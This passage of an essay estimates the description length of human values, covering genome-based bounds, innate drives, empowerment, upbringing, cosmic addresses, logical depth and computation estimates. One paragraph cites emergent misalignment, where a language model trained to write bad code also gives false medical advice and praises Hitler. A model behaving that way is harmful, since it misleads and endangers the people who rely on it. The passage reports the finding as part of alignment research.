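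The same difficulty limits what genes can build into a brain. If the cortex learns its concepts more or less from scratch, as Turner thinks likely, the concept of death will not form at a predictable place, so genes cannot build a circuit that detects thoughts about death and triggers fear. Nor can they build one that detects thoughts about cheating on a partner, or the belief that someone else has higher status. They can use signals that arrive at predictable places, such as those from the retina, so they could build a crude detector for cute faces, wired to the eyes and the brain's reward system.

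Turner rejects the idea that a circuit could make people care about each other by checking the part of the brain where the concept of a person usually forms. He points out that people born blind develop very different functional areas. If caring about others depended on checking the place where sighted people keep that concept, people born blind should lack something important.

He put the chance that genes can access several interesting kinds of thought at about 8%, lowered it to 3%, and then raised it to 30% in October 2024. He raised it because brains might do something similar to gradient routing, a training method that makes chosen kinds of learning happen in chosen parts of a network.

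Jacob Cannell, who runs a startup and writes about neuroscience and AI, suggests that evolution also gets around the problem by using crude detectors as pointers to learned concepts. For example, an innate circuit in an old part of the brain responds to roughly human shapes and symmetry. Later the cortex learns a much better concept of an attractive person. The two tend to be active at the same moments, which allows the old circuit to connect to the learned concept. Cannell calls this "correlation-guided proxy matching". If it works, a few bits of DNA can attach a drive to a concept far too complicated for genes to describe.

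Turner's argument restricts the content of innate circuits but not their number. A brain with ten thousand crude detectors, each wired directly to the eyes, ears or skin, would be consistent with it. A description of those detectors could still be long, so establishing a limit on their number requires counting them.

### Counting innate connections

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, points out in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* that people have only about 25,000 genes for the whole body (the usual figure for protein-coding genes is now nearer 20,000). He thinks a reliable tree detector would be too complicated to build from them. The innate detectors that researchers have found look much simpler. There is some evidence for an innate face detector in the human brainstem, but it responds to three dark blobs in a rough triangle. The circuit mice use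 to spot birds of prey reacts to a dark blob that expands in the upper part of the visual field.

The argument also applies to connections inside the brain. When people are malnourished, a signal from one small group of cells reduces the energy the body uses to keep warm. Chemistry doesn't favour this link over thousands of useless ones, such as one that gives malnourished people goosebumps. Natural selection had to select it, and some stretch of DNA has to encode it. Humans have too few genes to encode very many links like this.

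The number of genes is a loose limit, though, since genes work in combinations and much of the control over them is in the DNA between them. Counting bits is more informative. Suppose the hypothalamus and brainstem, where Byrnes locates most innate drives, contain a thousand distinct groups of cells. A table showing which groups send signals to which others would have a million entries and take up 125 kilobytes at one bit per entry. The full description would be longer, because the table doesn't record what each group computes, but the genome has plenty of room for it. The table is short because there are few cell groups.

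Byrnes reaches a similar size by a different method. He proposed to Cannell that fully describing the human reward function, the part of the brain that makes some things feel good and others bad, would take "thousands of lines of pseudocode". Cannell thought this sounded reasonable. At 40 characters a line, 5000 lines come to 200 kilobytes. Nobody has written those lines, and pseudocode assumes a reader who can fill in the details, so the figure is a guess about conditional complexity, the length of the description given what the reader already knows.

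The reward function is only part of g, which also has to include the learning rules. Byrnes thinks the cortex and several other large structures mostly run general-purpose learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain many small special-purpose parts. If so, the learning rules may be fairly short too, because the same design repeats across most of the brain. Nobody knows how many bits they take.

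### Cannell's case for empowerment

Cannell thinks the list of drives can be much shorter. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* he argues that most of what people want follows from a single drive to keep their options open. The idea of empowerment comes from work by Alexander Klyubin and colleagues in 2005, and *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* defines it as the information-theoretic capacity of an agent's "actuation channel". Let A be the agent's next sequence of actions and S what its sensors register afterwards. Then

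empowerment = max I(A; S),

where I(A; S) is the number of bits that knowing A provides about S, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If every action has a certain result, this is just the base-two logarithm of the number of distinguishable results. Someone who can walk to any of eight rooms has three bits of empowerment, and a prisoner who can't leave one spot has none.

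Cannell prefers to measure an agent's effect on the state of the world, because the original version measures the agent's control over what it sees. An agent standing in front of a mirror gains a lot of this control without gaining any power.

Cannell's argument starts from the same premise as Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter*, that brains cannot aim directly at reproductive success. Yudkowsky thinks evolution supplied a thousand separate desires instead, but Cannell thinks it relied mostly on one substitute, empowerment, because knowledge, wealth, status and good health are useful for almost any distant goal. He derives curiosity and even fun from empowerment too. He makes exceptions for sexual attraction and the related mechanisms of empathy, love and altruism. Somebody who cared only about empowerment would never spend $100 on a good dinner, and in discussion Cannell accepted that it covers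 only the long-term part of what people want.

As evidence, Cannell cites artificial agents that pursue only approximations of empowerment. In simple simulated worlds, they move to the centres of rooms, pick up keys, escape predators and learn to walk. These results show that a one-line objective can produce a good deal of sensible behaviour, but not that babies have that objective.

Byrnes doubts that people have an innate drive for empowerment, because an infant can't work out which actions will leave it with more options in twenty years. He thinks people have separate innate drives, such as a fear of heights, which together approximate a drive for empowerment. People who anger quickly may gain power because others learn not to provoke them, but that isn't why they get angry. Cannell replies that infants learn to control their own limbs with a general learning signal, and that the same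 signal leads them to try to influence what their parents think. He argues that the desire for status results from this learning and doesn't need to be inherited.

People may do something that increases their power because they have an innate drive to do it, as with breathing. They may also have learned from experience that it is useful, as with checking the weather forecast, or have worked that out or heard it from others, as with staying out of prison. Cannell counts status-seeking as learned, while Byrnes counts it as an innate drive. One argument for Byrnes's view is that people differ in how much they care about status, apparently in ways that depend partly on their genes. This would be odd if they all wanted status merely because it is useful.

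Whether Byrnes or Cannell is right matters less for the length of g. Byrnes's longer list is a few hundred kilobytes by the estimate above, and Cannell's shorter one would save at most that much. Empowerment also takes more to specify than its formula, because nobody can compute the maximum for a realistic world. A brain would need a way to approximate that maximum and a way to learn what its actions do.

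Both accounts also agree that the innate part can be simple even where the resulting preferences are elaborate. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) describes innate values as stand-ins for natural selection. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it, even if the animal has no concept of poison. But Heylighen holds that when people try to list the values they apply to an everyday choice, the list grows without limit.

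### The cell that reads the DNA

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the reference machine, and the estimate so far has assumed a living cell. Aliens who received a human genome with no instructions could not build a human from it, and lizard DNA in a human egg would probably not grow into a lizard. So 775 megabytes is an upper bound on a conditional complexity, the length of the innate machinery *given* a suitable egg and womb, just as 97,280 bytes is an upper bound on .kkrieger given a Windows computer. The 14-byte file in the compression contest similarly left out the random-number routine, which was in the decompressor. Critics of the genome bound want the total to include the interpreter.

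They are right that it belongs there, but there are reasons to think it doesn't add much. The genetic code, which matches groups of three bases to amino acids, is a table with 64 entries and takes fewer than 300 bits to write down. How a chain of amino acids folds into a protein follows from physics and chemistry, whose basic laws are short. A program that simulated them would run extremely slowly, but K doesn't count running time.

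The laws of physics don't describe an egg, so a simulation would also need a particular starting arrangement of molecules. The genome encodes most of the cell's machinery, including the parts that read DNA, so a description of the egg could refer to proteins by the numbers of their genes. Specifying the quantities of 20,000 proteins at 20 bits each would take 50 kilobytes, and the positions of the larger structures would add to that. One LessWrong commenter would be surprised if translating from the cell's language to the programming language C took more than 1 to 10 megabytes. This guess would have to be wrong by a factor of more than fifty for the interpreter to be longer than the raw genome.

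Another reply doesn't require estimating the interpreter. A counter-espionage officer who intercepts a note that reads "85" may have no idea what it means, but can still conclude that it gives the spy's superiors very little new information. Similarly, the length of the genome limits how many specific choices it can record, whatever reads it.

This reply assumes that the interpreter doesn't already contain the details of human drives, unlike the contrived computer with human values built into its hardware. The assumption holds for cells, because the machinery that reads DNA works in much the same way in yeast as in people. The differences between human drives and those of other species must therefore be almost entirely in the DNA or in what people learn.

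### Why a seed does not supply the design

Some critics object that DNA is more like a seed than a description. The video game Minecraft builds an enormous landscape from one short number, called a seed, so perhaps a small genome can produce drives far more complex than itself.

The counting argument for compression rules this out. A fixed generator produces one world from each seed, so n-bit seeds can produce at most 2^n worlds. The landscapes look rich, but almost nothing in them is what a particular player wanted. If a player wants a particular arrangement of blocks at a particular spot, and specifying it takes 100 bits, the player would have to try about 2^100 seeds to find one that produces it. At a billion seeds a second, that would take about 40 trillion years.

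The compression contest contains a small example of this. The team's compressor tried 65,536 seeds, which can produce at most 65,536 different sequences of a given length. It succeeded on the file whose seed was among them, but failed when Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on another pseudo-random file that the organisers had made with a different seed.

Protein folding is far harder to simulate than Minecraft's terrain, but that doesn't support the objection. Random DNA makes random proteins, which fold in complicated ways into shapes that are almost always useless. If a working drive needs 1000 bits of choices that chemistry doesn't favour and experience doesn't supply, natural selection has to put about 1000 bits into the genome. Complicated folding only makes those bits harder to locate when someone reads the genome.

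A short program can still produce an intricate design by searching for one. Given a simple goal and unlimited time, it could try every possible machine and print the one that best meets the goal. The result might have thousands of interlocking parts, but its Kolmogorov complexity would be low because the goal and the search procedure fully describe it. The genome bound therefore allows innate drives that look elaborate, as long as they can be specified briefly.

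The bound does not apply to what a brain learns. A child takes in new information every day, and none of it has to fit in the genome, whereas Minecraft's generator receives no input after the seed.

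## What upbringing, history and chance add

Some of a child's experiences change what she comes to care about. The bound K(v) ≤ K(g) + K(e|g) + c includes these experiences and luck in e, and the step from a grown brain to a set of values in the constant c. Luck and that step can each take many bits to describe, so each needs its own term.

Let n be developmental chance, the accidents of growth that neither genes nor surroundings determine. Identical twins who grow up together differ partly because of it. Let R be the rule that reads values off the finished brain (capitalized because r already stands for what the recipient of a specification knows). R is needed because a simulation of development produces a brain, not a list of what its owner prefers.

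### The accounting

Take the shortest programs for g, e, n and R and put them one after another. In front, put a fixed piece of code that runs each of them, simulates the development of g in the environment e, settles every chance event by looking up the next entry in n, and applies R to the resulting brain. The whole thing prints v, so

K(v) ≤ K(g) + K(e) + K(n) + K(R) + c.

Here c is the length of the fixed code, including the markers that show where each program stops. Strictly, the markers grow with the logarithm of the programs' lengths, but even a one-gigabyte program needs a marker of fewer than a hundred bits. *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?* (Tegmark, 1996) uses the same step in physics. A program for the final state of a system can contain the program for the initial state plus some numerical routines.

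If the recipient already has e as an input, the program for e can go:

K(v|e) ≤ K(g) + K(n) + K(R) + c.

A short g helps keep this conditional bound low if n and R are also short, but it does not reduce K(e). The objection from biology therefore supports a claim about K(v|e), not K(v).

K(v) could still be far below the full sum. It also has an upper bound that doesn't depend on how eventful the person's life was, because a description of their adult brain plus R is enough to produce v.

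### A trained network as an example

In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Turner compares the genome to a training algorithm. The genome specifies an adult brain and its concepts indirectly, much as programmers specify a trained network through the algorithm and the dataset.

An example with invented but realistic sizes shows how the terms compare. The training program takes 100 kilobytes, and the training text takes 10 terabytes after compression. A 64-bit seed generates the random starting weights. The trained network has 8 billion weights of one byte each. R is a 2-kilobyte script that describes pairs of situations to the network and records which one the network rates higher.

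The full bound on the network's ratings is then about 10 terabytes. The conditional bound, given the text, is about 102 kilobytes, a hundred million times smaller. The smaller figure is correct for the conditional complexity, but the program doesn't determine the ratings without the text. If the same program used chess games as its training data, it would produce a network that had learned nothing about friendship.

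The 10 terabytes of text are also a large overestimate of K(v). The 8 gigabytes of weights, the script and a little code to run the network are enough to produce the ratings, so K(v) is at most slightly over 8 gigabytes. Almost all the information in the text was either lost during training or never learned.

Chance adds only eight bytes in this example because the programmers chose a pseudorandom generator and know its seed. Nobody knows of a seed for a human brain, so to reproduce one particular person, n would have to include every accident of growth that affected that person's values.

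### How much of experience matters

*Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), an essay that by its own account goes well beyond the evidence, proposes that human values are mainly linguistic concepts. It suggests that the cortex learns these concepts mostly from language, and that they come to guide behaviour partly through their associations with low-level rewards. If this is right, much of what matters in e is what people say and write.

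One can guess how much information upbringing adds. Suppose somebody hears and reads 200 million words by the age of twenty, and each word takes ten bits after good compression. The total is 2 billion bits, or 250 megabytes, about three times the 78 megabytes of DNA that natural selection seems to maintain. Most of those words are about everyday matters, so the share that shapes values must be smaller, but nobody knows by how much.

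The words also reflect a long history. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, estimates that culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution, even if each generation passes on only one part in 10,000 of what it learns. Multiplying this by Kimura's old figure of 0.2 bits a year for natural selection gives 20,000 bits a year, or 25 megabytes in ten thousand years. Both the multiplier and Kimura's figure are uncertain, and much of what cultures pass on concerns practical skills rather than values. Still, the result lies within the range of 8 to 78 megabytes for the innate part, so there is no good reason to treat history as a small correction to the genome.

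### The bottleneck argument

In *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* (January 2026), LessWrong contributor Gunnar Zarncke argued that an AI has a chance of learning human values only because their innate part is small, since evolution squeezed human motivation through a few narrow channels. On this view, the inconsistency of human values, which many people see as an obstacle, is an expected result of lossy compression.

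The post relies on a formula by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns what an expert is trying to achieve by watching. Suppose that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of k features, and that a reward one step later counts for only γ times as much. The learner will, with probability 1 − δ, do within ε as well as the expert if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

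m ≥ [2k / (ε(1−γ))²] · ln(2k/δ).

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this gives:

| | k = 10 | k = 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 (looks about 10 steps ahead) | 1.2 million | 210 million |
| γ = 0.99 (looks about 100 steps ahead) | 120 million | 21 billion |

Zarncke concludes that "we are doomed" if learning complex values takes at least 20 billion samples, and that low-dimensional values would cut the number of samples needed by a factor of about 200.

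The arithmetic is right, but the formula shows only that 21 billion demonstrations are enough. Fewer might also work.

A bigger problem is that k counts only the weights, not the features. Ten weights of 16 bits each fit in 20 bytes, but one of the features could be fairness, and the formula assumes that the learner can already tell how fair a situation is. When this came up in the discussion under the post, one commenter pointed to emergent misalignment, in which a language model that learns to write bad code also starts giving false medical advice and supporting Hitler. One or a few directions in the model's internal activations often control the whole change, which suggested to the commenter that a model's grasp of morality takes up very little space.

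Another participant replied that the models probably have only one direction, or very few, for "elephant" too. That doesn't mean someone could explain elephants to an alien by sending a single 16-bit number. The direction works because the rest of the network already contains the concept, so the 16-bit number is evidence of low conditional complexity, given the network. The first commenter largely accepted this and proposed a safer upper bound of 8 gigabytes, since a model with 8 billion weights fits in that space and holds a decent approximation of goodness along with a great deal else.

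Another reply, from a commenter, is that the length of the brain's reward function is a poor bound on the length of the values a mind learns, because those values also depend on its "very high description length training data". An AI with a simple loss function can learn complicated values from complicated data, and so can a child. The commenter also doubted that the genetic bottleneck explains much, since any learning algorithm that works well needs a strong preference for simple solutions. This seems right to me. A bottleneck in g limits what the genes contribute, but the full bound still includes K(e).

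Zarncke proposes a test. If values have about ten dimensions, a predictor given a person's choices between pairs of options should stop improving much after roughly 150 choices. A positive result would be useful for predicting people. But the predictor must already be able to interpret the options, so the test would measure how many numbers it takes to describe a person, given prior knowledge of what people are like.

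### One person's values and an acceptable set

So far v has stood for the exact values of one adult, but a specification for practical use rarely has to be that exact. Let A be the set of value functions that people would accept as good enough. The shortest description of *some* member of A is no longer than the shortest description of any particular member, and may be far shorter.

The saving is easiest to see with chance. Suppose that, with genes and upbringing fixed, a fraction p of all possible chance histories would lead to an adult with acceptable values. A programmer can feed the simulation pseudorandom numbers instead of a real n, trying one seed after another. About 1/p seeds should be enough to find one that works, and recording its number takes about log₂(1/p) bits. That is one bit if half of all histories turn out well, and 20 bits if only one in a million does. The argument assumes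 that a good pseudorandom sequence affects development in the same way as real accidents, which is hard to doubt. So although K(n) may be enormous for a particular person, specifying any one of the acceptable histories adds very few bits.

One can try the same trick with e and use a typical childhood instead of a real one, but generating typical childhoods takes a longer program. Some of what a child needs is cheap to describe. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby have pointed out since the late 1980s that the genome can leave out whatever children reliably find in the world, such as solid objects, causes that come before effects, and the way a scene flows past a moving eye. A few pages of physics cover most of that. But children also need adults who talk to them and already have values, so the generator has to contain a society or grow one. (It could also take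 existing human records as an input, but then it describes values only conditionally.)

It is not obvious which society counts as typical. A comment under Turner's essay quotes results from the 1960s on the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Marshall Segall and colleagues tested people in 16 societies. American undergraduates saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer, while San foragers of the Kalahari were not fooled. The researchers suspected that growing up among rooms and boxes with square corners causes the illusion. If upbringing can change how long a line looks, it can presumably also change what people find shameful or sacred.

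This variation need not add much to the length of the description. Suppose people reject the values of 999 societies in every thousand, for example because those societies kept slaves. Given a program that generates societies, specifying an acceptable one then takes about ten more bits. But someone must already know which society to pick in order to write those bits.

### Does a shared environment drop out?

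Participants in a 2010 LessWrong discussion disagreed about whether the description needs to include e at all. One had suggested that a simple drive, roughly the wish for grandchildren, comes close to human values. Another objected that species reproduce in very different ways, and that each way would give an intelligent creature different values. On this view, human values should have a high Kolmogorov complexity, because a description must specify the genes, the early environment and our exact place in history.

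The defender replied that the aim was only to approximate human values, because people care little about details such as whether Jim prefers strawberry jam to raspberry. He argued that the environment can mostly be ignored because people and the proposed machine share it, and because development is canalised, meaning that it tends to reach the same result even when conditions vary.

Canalisation lowers K(v). If children in a thousand different villages all grow up to love their families, a description of that love doesn't have to mention the village. Sharing leaves K(v) unchanged and justifies only a switch to K(v|e).

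The opponent recognized part of this. He answered that a shared environment helps with storing a second person's values once the first person's are stored, but not with storing the first. He also held approximations to a strict standard. They should come within about ten bits of the truth, which leaves 2^10, or 1024, equally likely candidates. He guessed that the grandchildren heuristic was some 500 bits short, which would leave about 3 × 10^150 candidates.

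The defender then said that one could specify the environment by choosing the universe, galaxy, star, planet, latitude, longitude and time. He said this information "is already there" for anyone building a machine on Earth, though he wasn't claiming that it is simple. Another participant proposed a short program with an instruction such as "Do as your creators do", which would learn by example and get everything else from its surroundings.

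Both sides were right about the quantity they had in mind. A machine on Earth can use Earth as an input. But Arbital states the complexity-of-value thesis for an AI that has to be complete without looking at humans any further, so its programmers have to include e. The defender also overlooked that using Earth as an input adds to R, because a machine surrounded by people, dogs and traffic lights needs to know which of them to learn from and what to take as evidence of their values.

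### Locating humanity

The list of galaxy, star and planet suggests a more radical way to shorten the description. If simple physical laws produced the Earth and everyone on it, a program could run those laws from the beginning and then point to us, without separate terms for the genome, childhood or history. A commenter in the bottleneck discussion concluded that with unlimited computing power one could work out human values from "just a few bits".

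In *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2009) estimates that a program simulating the standard model of particle physics plus gravity might take ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and he suspects that the shortest version is as little as a tenth of that. He also estimates how much information it takes to locate one person. If all the stars that have ever existed, very roughly 3 × 10^22, are numbered by date of birth, the Sun's number takes 75 bits. Picking out the Earth from eight planets takes 3 more, and picking out one person from 7 billion takes 33, for a total of 111 bits, or 14 bytes.

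Physics and the address together would then be about a fifth the size of .kkrieger. That is tens of thousands of times shorter than the raw genome, which seems implausible.

Hutter leaves random noise out of this sum and adds it later. Quantum theory gives only probabilities for many events, and such events influenced where galaxies formed and which mutations occurred. A program that reproduces our universe has to record the outcomes of these events, because otherwise star number 10^22 could be any of countless stars. Hutter says this adds a huge constant to an otherwise elegant theory.

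Tegmark's paper offers a way to do without the record. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome occurs in some branch of the universe, so the program doesn't have to specify which one occurs. The universe as a whole may then contain almost no information, even though a single branch contains a great deal. Tegmark imagines a physicist, Angélica, who measures the spins of many atoms and writes down a 0 or a 1 for each. A short program can describe the total state, in which all possible sheets of results exist, but describing one particular Angélica's sheet takes one bit per atom.

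So the bits that recorded chance outcomes now specify a branch. Tegmark acknowledges that if the wave function collapses to one outcome, as other interpretations hold, each measurement adds a bit to the universe's own description. Describing one Angélica's results takes the same number of bits either way. *Is the Universe Really So Simple?*, a 2001 reply to Tegmark, objects that the laws of nature hold within any single branch and that cosmologists can study the information there. Human values likewise belong to people in particular branches, and a description of the whole doesn't single those people out.

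Hutter finds an extreme example of the same effect in the kind of theory he calls "a theory of nothing". A very short program can print the whole numbers in binary one after another (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on). This sequence contains every finite string of bits, including an exact specification of human values if one exists. But if that specification is a million bits long and begins with a 1, it appears in the sequence as the number with those million digits, and in general the only way to say where to look is to give that number.

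The accounting shows why no address can get around this. If a is the address, then

K(v) ≤ K(physics) + K(a) + K(R) + c.

K(v) is the same whichever route a programmer takes. If it is 10 megabytes and physics takes 20 kilobytes, then the address a and R must together take nearly 10 megabytes. So we can't conclude from the simplicity of physical law that human values are simple unless we also know that a and R are short.

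An address to *some* creatures with acceptable values may be much shorter than an address to us, for the same reason that a pseudorandom seed can replace a real developmental history. The more often such creatures arise, the shorter the address can be. Natural selection probably makes some values, such as caring about offspring, likely wherever intelligent animals raise their young, and those values would add little to the address. Values that depended on a historical accident would add more. Nobody knows how human values divide between these two kinds.

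R also grows in the cosmic version, because it has to find a person in a simulation of particles before it can read any values. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* discusses the simpler task of connecting the state of a universe to the data an observer receives, and suggests that the rule for this alone probably takes more bits than the laws of physics.

The short total could still be right. Schmidhuber, the computer scientist who tried to reduce value to compression progress, has argued that all apparent physical randomness is pseudorandom, the output of some small program. If so, the record of chance shrinks to that program, Hutter's 111 bits may be enough for the address, and K(v) may be no more than about 20 kilobytes plus R. Nobody has found such a program or ruled one out. Finding one would not tell us much about people. As Christiano (2011) points out in *Hazards for formal specifications*,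 if a deterministic universe has a short description, the best specification of a human being consists essentially of that description, and whoever has it has learned nothing about the human alone.

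## How long a short description takes to run

Even if Schmidhuber is right about randomness and human values have a very short description, anyone using that description would have to simulate the universe from its beginning until people appeared. K does not measure how long that simulation would take.

In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, imagines that pseudorandom choices had replaced every accident in the Earth's history. The complex things on such a planet would have very little Kolmogorov complexity, but generating them from a short description would take about as much computation as it does for ours.

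### Complexity with a time limit

One way to bring time in is to set a deadline. The time-bounded complexity of x, given y, is the length of the shortest program that prints x within T steps:

K^T(x|y) = min { |p| : U(p, y) = x within T steps }

Every string has at least one fast program, which contains the full string and prints it. If the time limit T is only long enough to run that program, K^T(x) can be as large as the length of x. A larger T allows slower, shorter programs, so K^T(x) falls in steps as T grows, until it reaches K(x).

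A short program can run for a very long time before it produces its output. Let BB(n), the busy beaver function, be the longest time that any program of at most n bits runs before it stops. BB grows faster than any computable function. Antunes, Souto and Vitányi prove in *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (2013) that for some sequences of strings, the running time of the shortest programs also outgrows every computable function. A proof that K(v) is small would therefore put no useful limit on the time it takes to produce v.

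A description that runs faster usually has to be longer, and the relevant measure for a user is K^T(v) for a T that is feasible in practice. *Kolomogorov complexity of human values*, the LessWrong post that uses the genome as an upper bound, makes this point about its own bound. An AI only slightly cleverer than people couldn't simulate societies atom by atom, so it would need human values in a form it could unpack. The post guesses that this form would take between 10^8 and 10^12 bytes. The low end comes from imagining how many good books somebody needs to raise a child or look after a zoo animal, and the high end from a hundred thick textbooks on each of a hundred subjects. Both figures assume a reader who already understands books, and the low one also assumes access to a language model, so they are guesses about conditional complexity. Still, most of that range lies above the 78 megabytes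 of DNA that natural selection seems to maintain.

### Logical depth

Bennett's logical depth measures how many steps it takes to produce an object from a short description. He first defined it as the running time of the shortest program that produces the object. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) explains that this program may be only a few bits shorter than a much faster one, so a small change to the reference computer could make the faster one shorter and change the depth enormously.

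So Bennett added a second number, the significance. An object x is *d-deep with s bits of significance* if every program that prints x in fewer than d steps is compressible by at least s bits. In other words, every program that prints x that quickly contains at least s redundant bits.

Bennett thinks of programs as explanations of how an object came about, and the wasted bits as ad hoc assumptions. In *Complexity in the Universe* he compares depth to a statistical test. Believing that an object deep with b bits of significance originated quickly is like believing that a fair coin came up tails b times in a row. A fossil is deep because only a long evolution makes it plausible. An old rock usually isn't, even if its isotopes show it is a billion years old, because a computer could simulate its uneventful history quickly. A string of zeros is shallow, and so is a string of coin flips, because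 the fastest way to produce the flips is to quote them and no other program is much shorter.

An example with a hash function shows how much the significance matters. A hash function scrambles any input into a short output, here 256 bits, in a way that nobody knows how to predict without doing the calculation. Take a program that does the following:

1. Start with 256 zeros.
2. Apply the hash function 10^15 times, each time to the previous result.
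3. Expand the final 256 bits into a gigabyte, by hashing them together with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Suppose the whole program is 5,000 bits long. An ordinary processor computes roughly ten million hashes a second, so the second step takes about 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years. More processors wouldn't speed this up, because each hash depends on the one before. The third step needs about 31 million hashes, which takes three seconds.

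Somebody who has run the program once can write a faster one that contains the 256-bit result and does only the third step. This adds 256 bits for the result but removes the loop, the number 10^15 and the starting string. If those took about 50 bits, the new program is about 200 bits longer than the old one, and it finishes in three seconds instead of three years.

The gigabyte is therefore 10^15 hashes deep only at significance levels up to about 200 bits, assuming the hash function has no hidden shortcut. Above that level, its depth drops to 31 million hashes. A program could avoid those hashes only by containing the gigabyte itself, which would take nearly 8 billion bits.

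The chance of guessing 200 bits correctly is about 1 in 10^60, so anyone who found the 5,200-bit program could be sure that somebody had done the long calculation. But storing 200 bits takes only 25 bytes. People who want to specify human values care about storage, so for them depth at low significance is a problem that somebody has to solve only once.

Antunes and colleagues construct a sequence of strings for which raising the significance by one bit, from the right starting value, reduces the depth by an amount that grows faster than any computable function.

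### Why depth grows slowly

The main theorem about depth is the slow-growth law. A fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do it only with low probability. The law holds with some slack, because one universal computer may need polynomially more time than another for the same job.

Bennett gives the example of a flask of sterile nutrient. If one bacterium falls in, the flask is full of bacteria a day later. Without that bacterium, the same change would require something like the origin of life. The full flask has hardly more depth than a single bacterium, because the rest were made by copying the first.

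The same reasoning applies to children. Growing up takes about twenty years, which is short compared with evolution, so it can't make an adult's values much deeper than the genes and surroundings that produced them. The rest of their depth came ready-made through DNA, parents, language and customs. This makes more precise the idea that a child inherits the results of a long history without repeating it.

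Depth can also be relative. An object y is deep relative to x if all the near-shortest programs that compute y from x are slow. In the hash example, the gigabyte is deep on its own at low significance, but shallow relative to the stored 256 bits. Bennett points out that two shallow objects can be deep relative to each other. For example, let d be a deep string and r an equally long string of coin flips. Flipping the bits of d wherever r has a 1 gives a third string that looks as random as r. Both r and the third string are therefore shallow, but anyone who has both can quickly recover d.

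For human values, the useful quantity is the depth of v relative to what the user already has. That depth may be enormous for a user who has only the laws of physics, but for one who has a genome and a record of a childhood, it is at most the time needed to simulate development.

### The genome as a stored result

The genome resembles the 256 bits in the improved program. Natural selection tried an enormous number of variants over hundreds of millions of years, and DNA records what survived, so a program that includes the DNA can skip that search. Bennett says that even a single DNA molecule contains evidence of a long history.

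The slow-growth law sets an upper limit on how deep the genome can be. If a computer could simulate evolution in t steps, evolution is unlikely to have produced anything much deeper than t. Nobody has a lower limit, since that would require showing that no equally simple cause could have made the same genome faster. Some of the genome adds length without adding depth. Bennett describes part of it as "frozen accidents", outcomes that could just as well have been different, and a program that generates the genome has to include these verbatim.

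Unlike the 256 bits, which need only three more seconds, a genome still has the whole of development to run. Bennett calls an object *ambitious* if it starts a computer on a long calculation but contains no evidence that the calculation has already been done. A genome is deep because of its past, but it is also ambitious, because it starts a person's development and holds no trace of the childhood that will follow.

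A program could also store the result of development, so there are at least three descriptions of one person's values. The first reruns evolution and might be very short, and it is the only one whose length K measures. The second stores a genome and a record of a childhood, which takes about a gigabyte, and has to run for twenty simulated years. The third stores the finished brain, which takes about 350 terabytes for the list of connections alone, and can start answering questions immediately.

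In *Computation and Civilization*, Bennett (2013) uses "the irony of inscrutability" to mean having information but lacking the computing power to use it. Someone with a sequenced human genome stored on disk, for example, lacks the computing power to work out human drives from it.

### Counting the operations

How serious the problem is depends on how many steps the description takes to run. Estimates usually count floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is an addition or multiplication of two numbers.

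*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020), a study of how much computing advanced AI might need, uses a central estimate of 10^15 operations per second for the human brain. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions between neurons, and each carries a signal roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. That makes 10^13 to 2 × 10^15 signals a second, so the estimate works out to between 0.5 and 100 operations per signal. At 10^15 operations per second, a twenty-year childhood (6.3 × 10^8 seconds) takes about 6 × 10^23 operations.

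A single current AI chip performs around 10^15 low-precision operations a second, so it could simulate one child's brain in real time. This estimate assumes that signals between neurons are the right level of detail, and that somebody knows the rules by which those signals change the brain. It also leaves out the child's body and surroundings, and everybody the child meets. Adding 150 simulated villagers raises the total to about 10^26 operations.

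Cotra also estimated that all animal brains over the course of evolution, since the first neurons, have performed about 10^41 operations. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, goes through the assumptions. Neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which the estimate rounds to 10^16. Very small animals seem to do about as much computing in total as the largest-brained ones, so the estimate is based on nematode worms. There are perhaps 10^20 to 10^22 of them, each performing 10,000 operations per second, for a total of 10^24 to 10^26 operations per second. Multiplying the middle of that range, 10^25, by 10^16 seconds gives 10^41.

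The arithmetic is fine, but the inputs are uncertain. The estimate applies modern population sizes to the whole period. It begins with neurons, so it omits the roughly three billion years in which cells evolved. It also covers only the one history that led to us, and a rerun of evolution might not produce humans.

Sempere is concerned that simulating the evolution of animals also requires simulating their environment. Someone replied in the discussion of Sempere's post that an environment needing little computing power might be enough, and that evolving an AI could look more like playing fairly simple games for an enormously long time. That may be right for evolving some kind of intelligence, but evolving creatures with *our* values is a stricter goal, since those values presumably depend on what our ancestors ate, feared and competed for. If the environment got as much computing power as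 the neurons, 10^25 operations a second, each square metre of the Earth's surface would get about 20 billion operations a second. That is a lot by the standards of video games, but far too little to simulate the molecules in a puddle.

The LessWrong post about the genome doesn't estimate how much computation its atom-by-atom simulation would take. An adult has about 7 × 10^27 atoms. Standard simulations of molecules advance in steps of about a femtosecond, so they need about 10^15 steps for each simulated second, and a typical step takes about 1,000 operations per atom. Simulating twenty years would therefore take about 4 × 10^54 operations. The total would be a little lower because a growing child has fewer atoms than an adult, but much higher if the simulation treated chemical reactions properly, which requires quantum mechanics.

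By these figures, simulating one child's upbringing atom by atom takes over ten trillion times as much computation as simulating evolution neuron by neuron. The level of detail therefore affects the amount of computation more than the length of the history does.

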